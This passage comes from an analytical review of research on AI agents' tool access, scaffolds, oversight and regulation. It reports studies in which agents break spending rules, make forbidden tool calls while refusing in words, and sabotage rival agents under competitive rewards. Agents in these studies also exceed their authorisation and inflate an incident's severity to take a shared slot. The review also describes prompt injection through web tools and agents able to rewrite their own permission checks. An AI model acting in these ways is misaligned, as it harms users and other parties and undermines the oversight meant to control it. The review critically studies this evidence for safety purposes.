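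But these results don't show that planning matters more than access either, because most of the scaffolds gave the agent enough access to do the task. The researchers were comparing ways of using that access. A model that couldn't open a web page or run a command would fail most of these tasks however well it planned. An experiment to separate the effects of access and planning would test each model in four conditions, with few or many tools and with or without planning aids. None of these comparisons did that, though Starace's came closest because two of his scaffolds had the same tools.

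To limit an agent, a company can take back access by closing an account or removing a permission, but it can't easily take back a planning aid. Starace's planner prompt is only a few sentences long, so anyone with access to a model can write a similar one, and a user might write a better one than the company has tried. For a similar reason, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering work tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others.

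### Models that improve their own scaffolds

Models can also tune scaffolds. In *HARNESS²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models rewrote scaffolds while the weights of the model doing the task stayed the same. The editing model could change eight parts of the scaffold, including the main instructions, memory, scripts, sub-agents and "skills", which are instructions for particular kinds of work.

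The agent first attempts a task in an ordinary scaffold. The editor reads the record of the attempt and writes two revised scaffolds, one to correct general working habits and the other to help with the subject of the task. The agent tries the task again in each. The editor compares the attempts, combines the changes that seem to have helped, and has the agent do the task in the combined scaffold. The editor has no answer key, so it judges the changes by how the agent behaved. It saves the new scaffold and any lessons in a library for later tasks.

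On WorkBuddy-Bench, a test of office-style work, this raised GLM-5's average score from 64.2 to 75.7, above the 72.4 that Gemini 3.5 Flash had scored in the ordinary scaffold. In the main experiments, a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, edited the scaffolds for weaker ones. Xu and colleagues also ran a separate test in which each model edited its own scaffold, and all five models improved on all three benchmarks. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of them, gained between 3.0 and 5.5 points, and GLM-5 gained 13.7 points on a benchmark of legal work.

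Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 43.1 on a professional task because it never compared figures across its source files or reopened its finished documents to check them. Its score rose to 77.8 when a revised scaffold told it to list its inputs, trace each figure to its source and run a checking script. It could already open the files and check the figures before the revision, so the gain came from better planning.

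Part of the improvement comes from trying the same task several times. Xu and colleagues counted the computing cost of every attempt, and no other method they compared did better for the same cost. But when the editor revised the scaffold without trial runs or saved lessons, the average score on coding tasks fell from 73.4 to 63.2, so a strong model can make a scaffold worse if it can't see the results of its changes.

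The improvement also builds on itself only within limits, because every new task starts from the original scaffold, the models and the revision procedure stay fixed, and only the library of saved scaffolds and lessons grows. Removing the library lowered scores by 3.1 points on WorkBuddy-Bench and 1.8 points on JobBench, a test of longer professional tasks. Some products already include a simpler version of the idea. Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes, a popular scaffold from Nous Research, has agents write and improve their own skills.

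Xu and colleagues kept the agent's environment the same, so the agent planned better without gaining new accounts or permissions. In many products, however, the scaffold also contains the checks that decide which commands an agent may run. An agent that could rewrite its whole scaffold could rewrite those checks too, unless something outside the scaffold enforced the same limits.

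## Does access to tools change how a model behaves?

The scaffold experiments measured how many tasks an agent completed, but a tool that helps an agent finish a task can also help it break a rule. With a payment account, the travel model's mistakes can cost money. The account might also make those mistakes more common, if a model that can pay is more likely to exceed a spending limit than one that can only talk about the limit.

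### Bad choices and their consequences

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, defines the choice and the harm as separate events. A model is compromised if it requests an action outside the authority that its task gives it. Harm occurs only if the system then carries out the request. Over many runs, this gives:

harm rate = share of runs with an unauthorised request × share of those requests that the system carries out

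Suppose the travel model is inclined to break its spending limit in 5% of conversations. Without an account it can't spend money, so the harm rate is zero, and with one the rate is 5%. If having an account also makes the model more inclined to overspend, the rate might instead rise from zero to 20%. Someone who sees only the increase can't tell how much of it comes from a change in the model's choices.

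If access to tools only lets a model's bad choices take effect, a developer can test the model in a chat window and predict fairly well what it will do with tools. If access also changes the choices, the chat test is a poor predictor, and each new tool adds risk both by changing what the model chooses and by letting its bad choices take effect.

To test whether access to tools changes a model's behavior, researchers have to keep the model and its instructions the same and change only the access. This is difficult because a model without a payment tool can't choose to pay. Researchers can treat what the model writes as a stand-in for what it would do, or leave the tool in place and change how they present it.

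### A payment limit with and without tools

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) used the models' written output. They built a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger payments to get around the limit. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Mistral 7B, two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

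Each model received 250 requests in three settings, for 1,500 runs in all. It had no tools in one setting, a transfer tool that let violations go through in another, and a transfer tool that blocked them in the last. Some requests were plain, while others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed special authority or appealed to an emergency. The table shows how often each model broke the rules, counting its written advice when it had no tools and its attempted or completed transfers when it did.

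| Request | Llama 3.1, text only | Llama 3.1, tools | Mistral 7B, text only | Mistral 7B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | none reported | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | none reported | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that tool access causes models to break rules they otherwise follow. The rise for Llama 3.1 is striking, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because the text-only model had no way to make a forbidden transfer, so its rate had to be zero. It also lost nothing by declining. A fairer baseline would have the model write out, as ordinary text, the exact order it would send to the bank.

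The abstract also claims that both models complied perfectly in text, but the figures show that Mistral broke the rules on emergency requests just as often without tools as with them. Both models are also old, with Mistral 7B dating from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024.

Another of their findings may come from the way they counted. On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of runs but completed one in only 41%. Yu and colleagues argue that blocking hid many of the model's attempts. But the bank blocked violations in half of the runs with tools, and 41 is half of 82. The simplest explanation is that the model attempted violations equally often with and without blocking, and succeeded whenever the bank didn't block it.

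Llama 3.1 correctly declined all the plain requests in text, but it attempted forbidden transfers on most of them when it had a transfer tool. A developer who had tested only its written answers would have badly misjudged what it would do with the tool.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared written refusals with actions on requests that are harmful in themselves. Five open-weight models received matching requests in a plain chat and with tools available, in areas such as finance and healthcare. In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests. With tools and ordinary wording, each model made unsafe tool calls on some of the requests it had refused in chat, from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B.

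The instructions differed slightly, because the versions with tools named the tools to use. The measure also counts only requests that a model refused in chat and then handled unsafely with tools, leaving out requests that changed in the opposite direction. The overall rates are more mixed. Qwen3-14B failed to refuse 25% of the harmful requests in chat and made unsafe calls on 54% with tools. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, failed to refuse 37% in chat and made unsafe calls on 17% with tools. Three of the five models made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. Because these are different kinds of failure, this doesn't show that tools made those three models safer, but it weakens the claim that tools made all five worse.

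Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with refusing. In four of the five models the pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by making the model call no tool at all. The presence of tools, or the wording that came with them, therefore seems to change how a model processes a request, but this pattern explains only part of the change.

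Models can also refuse a request and still act on it in the same conversation. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found runs in all six where the model made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final reply. There were still 219 such runs when the models were told to check that each action was authorised.

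Their scoring makes some of these cases less alarming than they sound. In most of the areas they tested, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden, and they judge what the model says only by its final reply. A model that opens a record, reads it and declines to pass it on is therefore scored as refusing in words but misbehaving in action. An organisation that must not let anyone open the record would still consider this a failure.

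When Cartagena and Teixeira blocked the forbidden tool calls, the models attempted them just as often as before, though less private information leaked. In Hagverdiyev's terms, the block reduced the harm without changing the models' choices.

Whether a model uses a tool can also depend on the request. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven small open-weight models, each with one tool for reading web pages, and gave them the same web address each time. When the request was to summarise the page, the models called the tool 95% to 100% of the time. When the request was to use the page for something harmful, the rate ranged from 8% to 90%, depending on the model. Replacing the harmful action in a request with a neutral one changed the rate by 19 percentage points on average, while replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8.

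A model can do harm in text without using a tool. Mistral 7B, the model with the 8% rate, gave harmful answers from its own knowledge in about 65% of the cases where it didn't use the tool. Counting only harm done through the tool would have made it look like the safest of the seven models, when it was one of the worst.

### A tool that is always there

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, avoided the problem of comparing words with actions by keeping the tool available throughout. In each episode, two agents running on the same model shared a system that tests and releases software. Each was responsible for finishing one release before a deadline, and both needed the same limited pool of machines. Their permissions were wider than their assignments, so either agent could cancel or restart the other's work, which would make the other's release fail. Kanchi calls either action a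 crossing and counts crossings by applying a fixed rule to the logs, without using a model as judge.

Kanchi varied three things, each with two settings, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

- **Reward.** An agent was paid either for its own result alone or for how well it did relative to the other agent.
- **Listing.** The prompt either did or did not list the action against the other agent among the candidate actions.
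- **Payoff.** The prompt either did or did not state what the action would achieve.

Under the competitive reward, an agent's score was 50 plus half the difference between its result and the other agent's, where a finished release counted as 100 and a failed one as 0. An agent that failed while the other succeeded scored 0, but if it made the other fail too, it scored 50. The prompt contained no instruction to interfere, but an agent could raise its score by doing so.

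Kanchi ran 52 episodes of each combination with each of three models. The table gives the number of episodes with a crossing.

| Reward | Action listed? | Payoff stated? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

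The agents had the tool and the permission in every episode, but none crossed unless the prompt listed the action. With the action listed, adding both competition and a stated payoff raised Sonnet 4.5's crossing rate from 0% to 100%. In 88% of the crossings in this environment, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its standing against the other agent in its written reasoning.

Kanchi describes this as an effect of affordances, but the affordance, in the sense used here, never changed. The list made the action easier to notice. A perfect planner would not need the list because it would already have considered every use of its tools, so the list is more like a planning aid in a scaffold than new access. If that is right, a better planner might think of the action without the list. The list may also have made the action look like something the agents' owners approved of. Kanchi's experiment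 can't distinguish between these explanations.

The set-up exaggerates the temptation in one respect. Simulations showed that the agent that started behind could still finish its release on time by legitimate means, but it never did in 1,247 episodes. So the agents may have crossed when they could find no honest way to succeed. GLM-5 also returned empty replies to roughly 30% of calls in two of the combinations without the listed action, which makes its zeros there less informative.

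Kanchi had earlier found a similar pattern in a smaller test with six models and 10 episodes per condition. It took place in another simulated workplace, where two agents handled security incidents and competed for a single slot that each needed to resolve its own incident. Sonnet 4.5 never crossed when the action was missing from the list, crossed in 6 episodes when it was listed, and crossed in 9 when its effect was also stated. Kanchi writes that no model crossed without the listed action, but the results table shows that GLM-5 did so once. One case in 10 is weak evidence, though it suggests that a model can come up with the action unprompted.

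Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never crossed in 50 episodes each, 30 in the security workplace and 20 in the software one. Neither was in the main experiment, which had 52 episodes per combination. In the version where Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in 9 of 10 episodes, each newer model had only 10 episodes. A model that crossed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of never crossing in 10 episodes, but a fall from 9 in 10 to zero is far too large to put down to chance. Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test.

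The newer models often described the crossing in their reasoning and then rejected it. About 88% of their stated reasons concerned harm or fairness to the other agent, and only about 28% mentioned that the work was assigned to someone else. A model that holds back because of harm or fairness might still take an unauthorised action that seems to hurt nobody.

### Blocking the crossings

Kanchi also tested two ways of enforcing the assignments, in a version of the security workplace redesigned so that both agents could meet their deadlines. The first was a fixed rule that blocked any action on the other agent's incident, and the second was a smaller model that judged each action before it went ahead. Each combination of model and defence ran for 40 episodes.

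Without a defence, agents crossed in 27 of 40 episodes with Sonnet 4.5, 24 with DeepSeek V3.2 and 3 with GLM-5. The other agent missed a deadline it could have met in 15, 14 and 0 episodes, respectively. Both defences stopped every crossing, though the fixed rule was certain to do so because it refused exactly what Kanchi counted as a crossing. Missed deadlines also fell to one across all the defended episodes, which is a more useful result. Under the fixed rule, both agents finished their work in all 40 episodes, compared with 16 for Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 without it. So in this workplace, the block prevented most of the harm and still let the agents do their jobs.

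The one missed deadline resulted from an action the agent was allowed to take. The workplace gave the shared slot to the most severe incident, and each agent could set the severity of its own incident. An agent could exaggerate that severity to take the slot from the other agent. Neither defence blocked this, because the agent was changing only an incident assigned to it. Kanchi reports five such exaggerations in the defended episodes.

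Any rule about which objects an agent may touch has the same flaw as these two defences. It can't stop harm done through a shared queue, because the harmful action and the honest one differ only in their numbers. To tell them apart, the system would need its own evidence of how severe the incident was.

### When only the instructions set the limit

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the more ordinary case, where an agent has no rival and its instructions don't spell out who owns what. For example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some of them itself. Zhang and colleagues count this as acting beyond authorisation even if the user would have agreed to every deletion.

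AuthorizationBench is a set of 286 simulated tasks based on 44 real cases from news reports, forums, research papers and other documents. The study ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three scaffolds, for 6,864 runs. As in the case of Jason Lemkin's database, the instructions were the only barrier to the unauthorised action. The test measures how often agents overstep when they can, and what makes this more or less common. It can't measure the effect of access, because every agent had enough access to overstep.

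The agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The true figure could be higher, because the judge looked only for the actions that Zhang and colleagues had specified for each task. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so we can learn little from them about agents that work for days.

Agents overstepped at almost the same rate with higher reasoning effort (19.1%) as with lower (19.3%). Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and scaffold, agents that completed more tasks did not overstep more or less often. GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed about 95% of their tasks, but GLM-5.3 had the highest rate of overstepping, 26.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest, 10.5%. Among these four models, completing a task and staying within its bounds seem to be separate skills.

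In matched pairs of tasks, agents also overstepped about as often when the unauthorised action would do direct harm (17.9% of runs) as when it wouldn't (20.8%), a gap small enough to be chance. Ordinary pressures, such as those in a user's instructions or a colleague's message, led to more overstepping (23.5%) than text planted by an attacker (17.6%). Developers may have trained their models more thoroughly to resist attackers than to notice when they are being too helpful.

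Agents that asked the user a question before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, scaffold, effort and subject area. But caution could lead an agent both to ask and to stay within bounds, so forcing a careless agent to ask might reduce overstepping by less than this difference.

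### Safety scores inside a scaffold

The software around a model, called a scaffold, might change its behaviour even without giving it significant access to tools. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested this with six models on four standard benchmarks, which covered bias, truthfulness, flattery and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The models answered either directly or inside one of three scaffolds. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112, after excluding empty replies and some that came from the wrong model or prompt.

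| Set-up | Share of safe answers |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75.9% |
| ReAct | 75.1% |
| A second call that criticises the first answer | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce (splitting the question into parts and combining the answers) | 68.6% |

The first two scaffolds made almost no difference. The drop was larger under map-reduce, but much of it came from the test format. Most questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split a question up. When Gringras retested five models with the options restored, four recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, while Llama 4 recovered none.

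In a separate experiment, Gringras asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The form changed the safety scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points, partly because each form needed its own scoring method. When the form stayed the same, a scaffold that passed the whole question to the model barely changed the totals. In multiple-choice form, the models gave 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. In open-ended form, they gave 837 compared with 843.

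Models varied widely around these averages. On the flattery test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Gringras's study is good evidence that wrapping a model in software doesn't by itself make its answers much less safe. It is weak evidence about the effect of access to tools, because the only tools in the ReAct scaffold were a calculator, a search of the question's own text and a notepad. None of them could delete a file or spend money, and about three-quarters of the runs never used them.

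### Differences between models and between settings

In AuthorizationBench, the rate of overstepping varied by 8.3 percentage points between models, from 15.4% to 23.7%, but by only 1.6 points between scaffolds. All three scaffolds gave the agents the same task and main tools. Changing what a model read had much larger effects. Listing an action and stating its payoff raised Sonnet 4.5's crossings from 0 to 52 out of 52. In Gringras's study, losing the answer options changed scores far more than adding a critic did. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, editing a few sentences of the standing instructions changed the rate of safe tool use by at least 21 points for every model.

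This may also explain an exception in AuthorizationBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs with two of the scaffolds and 18.9% with the third. Each scaffold had its own built-in instructions, so the model received a slightly different prompt in each.

How much a setting matters depends on the model. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, changing the wording shifted the most sensitive model's results by 57 points. When Gupta and colleagues added a safety reminder to neutral instructions, the share of refused requests that still led to unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. In Kanchi's tests, a listed action and a competitive reward swayed Sonnet 4.5 but not Sonnet 5.5. Kanchi doesn't explain the difference, and Anthropic could have changed the training in many ways between the two versions.

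The evidence that access to tools makes bad choices more common is mixed. It is strongest for older and smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-14B, in experiments that also changed the wording or the measure. In Kanchi's experiment, which kept the tools and permissions fixed, agents with full access left each other alone until the prompt pointed out the opportunity. A company could therefore make an agent much more likely to misuse its access without changing its permissions, for instance by giving it a list of everything it can do.

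## How much access are agents given, and what do the rules say?

The more access people give agents, the more it matters how often agents misuse it. Evidence on how much access people give is limited. The best evidence comes from counts of the tools that developers publish and install, and from one company's records of how people use its products.

### Counting the tools

For *How are AI agents used?*, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford collected tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in November 2024 for connecting models to other software. Developers package these tools in small programs called MCP servers. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 19,388 servers containing 177,436 tools.

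Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each tool as a perception tool (which reads data), a reasoning tool (which analyses it) or an action tool (which changes something outside the agent, for example by sending an email). It also labelled each server as narrow-purpose if it gives access to a constrained environment, such as one company's ticket database, or general-purpose if it gives access to an open one, such as the web or a whole computer. Human experts who checked samples agreed with 81% of the tool labels and 72% of the server labels, so the figures for general-purpose tools are less certain.

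Stein estimated use from monthly download counts in the two main libraries where programmers get such software. The counts covered 3,854 of the servers. Each tool in the table belongs to one of the first three rows and one of the last two.

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
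| Narrow-purpose | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| General-purpose | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, though their share of published servers stayed at about 21%. So the change came mostly from developers' choices about which servers to install. Browser-control software such as Microsoft's Playwright was among the popular choices. Total downloads grew from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

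However, a download shows only that someone installed a server, and an agent may never have used it. A team that sets up a new virtual machine every morning can add a download each time, while a connector built into a popular chatbot adds none. Stein also treats one download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a calendar server has one tool for reading appointments and nine for changing them, each download counts as nine uses of action tools, even if the user only wants to see the day's meetings. The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore good evidence that developers are installing software that can act, but weaker evidence about what their agents do.

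The downloads also reflect what programmers want. Tools for software and other computing work made up about 90% of downloads, compared with about 80% of the uses that Smithery recorded.

### Why general-purpose action tools matter most

A tool that only sends cryptocurrency can do one kind of damage, and its owner can work out in advance how bad that could be. But a tool that moves and clicks a mouse lets an agent do nearly anything a person could do at the same computer, including sending cryptocurrency. Adding one such tool can therefore widen an agent's action space more than adding a hundred narrow ones, so the number of tools is a poor measure of access.

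Of the downloads of general-purpose servers, 94% were for servers that can act, while 95% of downloads of perception tools were for narrow ones. Agents that only read tend to use a controlled connection, while agents that can change things increasingly work in open environments, which makes them harder to govern. An owner can allow or block a cryptocurrency tool, but a browser can download malware as well as the file the user needs. When Stein wrote, Claude Code handled this by asking the user to review potentially risky uses of general-purpose tools, which becomes tiring as those uses multiply.

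General-purpose tools also depend more on the model's planning. A narrow tool often contains a stored plan, as the fare search does, whereas an agent with a mouse has to work out every click. General-purpose tools are very useful to a strong planner but not to a weak one, so better models are probably one reason these tools are popular. Stein's figures can't be used to measure how much better models contributed, because download counts don't include which model will use the tool.

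To estimate the stakes, Stein matched action tools to occupations and used an American survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most of the tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Finance is the main exception, and the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The method gives each tool the score of its whole occupation. This can overstate the danger, since tools for medicine, for example, process images but don't prescribe drugs. It can also understate the danger, since a browser tool that supports programming can make payments too.

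The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein counted a server if it had even one sign, such as a coding agent's name in the record of changes. The method therefore includes servers where the AI did very little and misses AI-assisted servers that show no sign of it, and some of the rise could come from programmers labelling AI work more often. People presumably still decided what most of the servers should do, but programmers' time now limits the supply of tools much less than it did.

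### Whether tools decide the harm

Stein argues that the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and that the agent's tools determine whether this tendency leads to harmful actions. A misaligned agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but can't delete the user's files. Stein points to agents that deleted live databases and exposed the records of hundreds of thousands of patients, which they could do only because they had tools for running code and changing data.

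This is much like Hagverdiyev's division between bad choices and their consequences, and it has the same weakness, because an agent's tendency to misbehave depends on its surroundings as well as its model. When given a payment tool, Llama 3.1 attempted far more forbidden transfers than its written answers suggested. Sonnet 4.5 interfered with another agent only when its prompt listed the opportunity to do so.

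Tools can also expose an agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to redirect the agent. Stein says this is more likely when an agent reads the open web. An agent that can both search the web and send email can find a harmful instruction through search and carry it out by email. Scoring each tool separately would miss this risk, because web search is a perception tool and looks harmless by itself.

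### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free, open-source program, combines most of these tools in one agent. People install it on their own computers and connect it to a language model, which then works as a personal assistant. Jin, Zhang and colleagues describe its design in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). The agent can exchange messages through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, read files, operate a browser and keep records from one conversation to the next. Users can extend it with "skills" written by strangers, available from an online collection called ClawHub.

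Much of this access comes from the user's existing accounts. If the browser is already logged in to a shop or an email service, the agent can act there as the user without the service deciding whether to admit an AI system. Jin and colleagues also consider combinations of tools, such as a browser that picks up an attacker's instructions and a file tool that then opens private documents. Because OpenClaw keeps its records, an instruction planted in one conversation could affect a later one, possibly with a different person. The design allows these weaknesses, but their existence doesn't show how often attackers use them.

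The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that OpenClaw launched with limited security controls and has permissive default settings. IMDA drew on the experience of organisations that had tried OpenClaw, including Microsoft and the transport company Grab. It advises against creating a single "all-powerful" agent and against installing OpenClaw on a main work or personal device that holds sensitive data. A company's security staff may enforce this advice, but someone who installs OpenClaw at home has to know about the advice and accept that following it makes the assistant less useful.

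### What people let agents do

Companies often restrict agents more than OpenClaw's default settings do. Stein cites a survey of people who deploy agents in which 68% said they restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

Coding agents usually get more freedom. Until August 2026, Claude Code's default setting was to ask the user to approve each action. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company studied how people moved away from that setting as they gained experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working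 until it stops.)

Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. Watching may work well in programming, where a user can usually test the result and undo a mistake, but it gives less protection against an action that finishes before anyone can interrupt it.

The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) also grew, from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Their length rose smoothly, whereas it should have jumped with each new release if better models had been the only cause. Anthropic concludes that people allow its models less autonomy than the models could handle. The turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users were joining.

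In the same study, Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made by agents that its customers had built. Claude classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, 73% as having a person involved in some way, and 0.8% as irreversible. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the first two figures are probably too high. But some customers may have safeguards that Claude couldn't detect.

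At an irreversible rate of 0.8%, one call in 125 can't be undone, and a single long task can need more than 125 calls. Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

### Approval as a formality

Approval limits an agent only if people sometimes refuse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, so they evidently review whole plans more carefully than single commands.

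Many users also no longer see some permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program written in Python or another language, so in practice the agent can do almost anything. An organisation that assumed such an agent needed human approval would overestimate its control over it.

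Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change. In August 2026 it made the automated check, called auto mode, the default in Claude Code for most individual subscribers and small teams, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. By Anthropic's count, teams and businesses that use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, so the company has both commercial and safety reasons to prefer it.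 Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is believable, because people tend to get careless when they answer the same question dozens of times.

In auto mode, software reviews each of Claude Code's actions in place of the user, but Claude Code can still reach whatever its user's account can reach.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has stricter requirements for general-purpose models that present "systemic risk". Recital 111, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, is based on the view that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the European market.

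Capabilities are hard to measure, so the EU AI Act uses the computing power spent on training as a rough substitute. It presumes that a model presents systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount, initially 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold doesn't measure access, and a model trained far beyond it could be connected to nothing but a chat window.

The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria include the model's training data, its number of users, its level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". In its answers to common questions about the Act, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in such a decision, though it describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

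This criterion is awkward to apply, because a model's maker often doesn't decide which tools the model has. If the travel company's supplier sells the same model to a thousand businesses, some will give it a payment account and others will give it no tools. The EU's Code of Practice partly deals with this by generally requiring an assessment of all the versions of a model that together create the risk.

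The Code also requires developers who sign it to consider both what a model can do and what it has access to. However, the European Commission notes that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

The Act regulates complete AI systems mainly by what people use them for. A system is "high-risk" if it does certain kinds of work in listed areas, such as education or critical infrastructure, or if it is part of certain regulated products. Its provider must keep logs and provide for human oversight, among other duties. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and on 2 August 2028 for others, according to the European Commission.

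Under the EU AI Act, full control of someone's computer doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. A person could run OpenClaw on a small model, well below the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, and connect it to their email, files and bank account. The model probably wouldn't count as a systemic risk, and the system probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Some of the Act's other rules, including its bans on harmful manipulation, would still apply.

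### Singapore's framework

Access is one of the main concerns in guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA distinguishes an agent's action space, meaning the actions available to it, from its autonomy, which it says depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved.

IMDA treats risk as a function of how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, and lists factors for each:

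- **Impact** depends on the area of work, access to sensitive data, access to outside systems, the range of possible actions (including whether the agent can only read or also write), and whether the actions are reversible.
- **Likelihood** depends on autonomy, the complexity of the task, exposure to outside systems, the use of agents from other companies, and the complexity of the whole system.

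An agent connected to the internet can leak data to other companies and receive an attacker's instructions from them.

These factors do not include the model's ability, though IMDA says the list is not complete. Task complexity comes closest, but a task that is too hard for one model may be easy for another. Two agents with the same tools and instructions would therefore get similar assessments even if one planned much better. This could overstate the danger of accidents from the better planner, which makes fewer mistakes, and understate the danger of deliberate misbehaviour, because the better planner could do more with the same tools.

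In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a software firm based in Singapore, sorted its agent's work without measuring the model. It scored each type of internal IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live software.

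The sorting depends on judging each type of request correctly. Dayos treats password resets as low-severity and fully reversible. Staff can reset a password again, but if an attacker tricks the agent into resetting someone else's, the attacker could read private messages before anyone notices. Dayos reviews a sample of these requests every two weeks, which might be too late to prevent this.

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. It applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including agents bought from another company, so it covers many agents outside the EU Code's safety chapter, but it has less legal backing.

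### Developers' own policies

The safety policies of leading AI companies are based mainly on model capabilities. A company sets a level of ability that it considers dangerous, tests whether its models reach that level, and commits to stronger safeguards if one does. Stix and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind, which has committed to assessing capabilities that could help a system "undermine human control".

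These policies apply safeguards when a model's abilities reach a threshold. The safeguards may limit the model's tools or who can use it, but access alone doesn't trigger them. A model below every threshold could get write access to a hospital's records, and the hospital would have to rely on its own rules.

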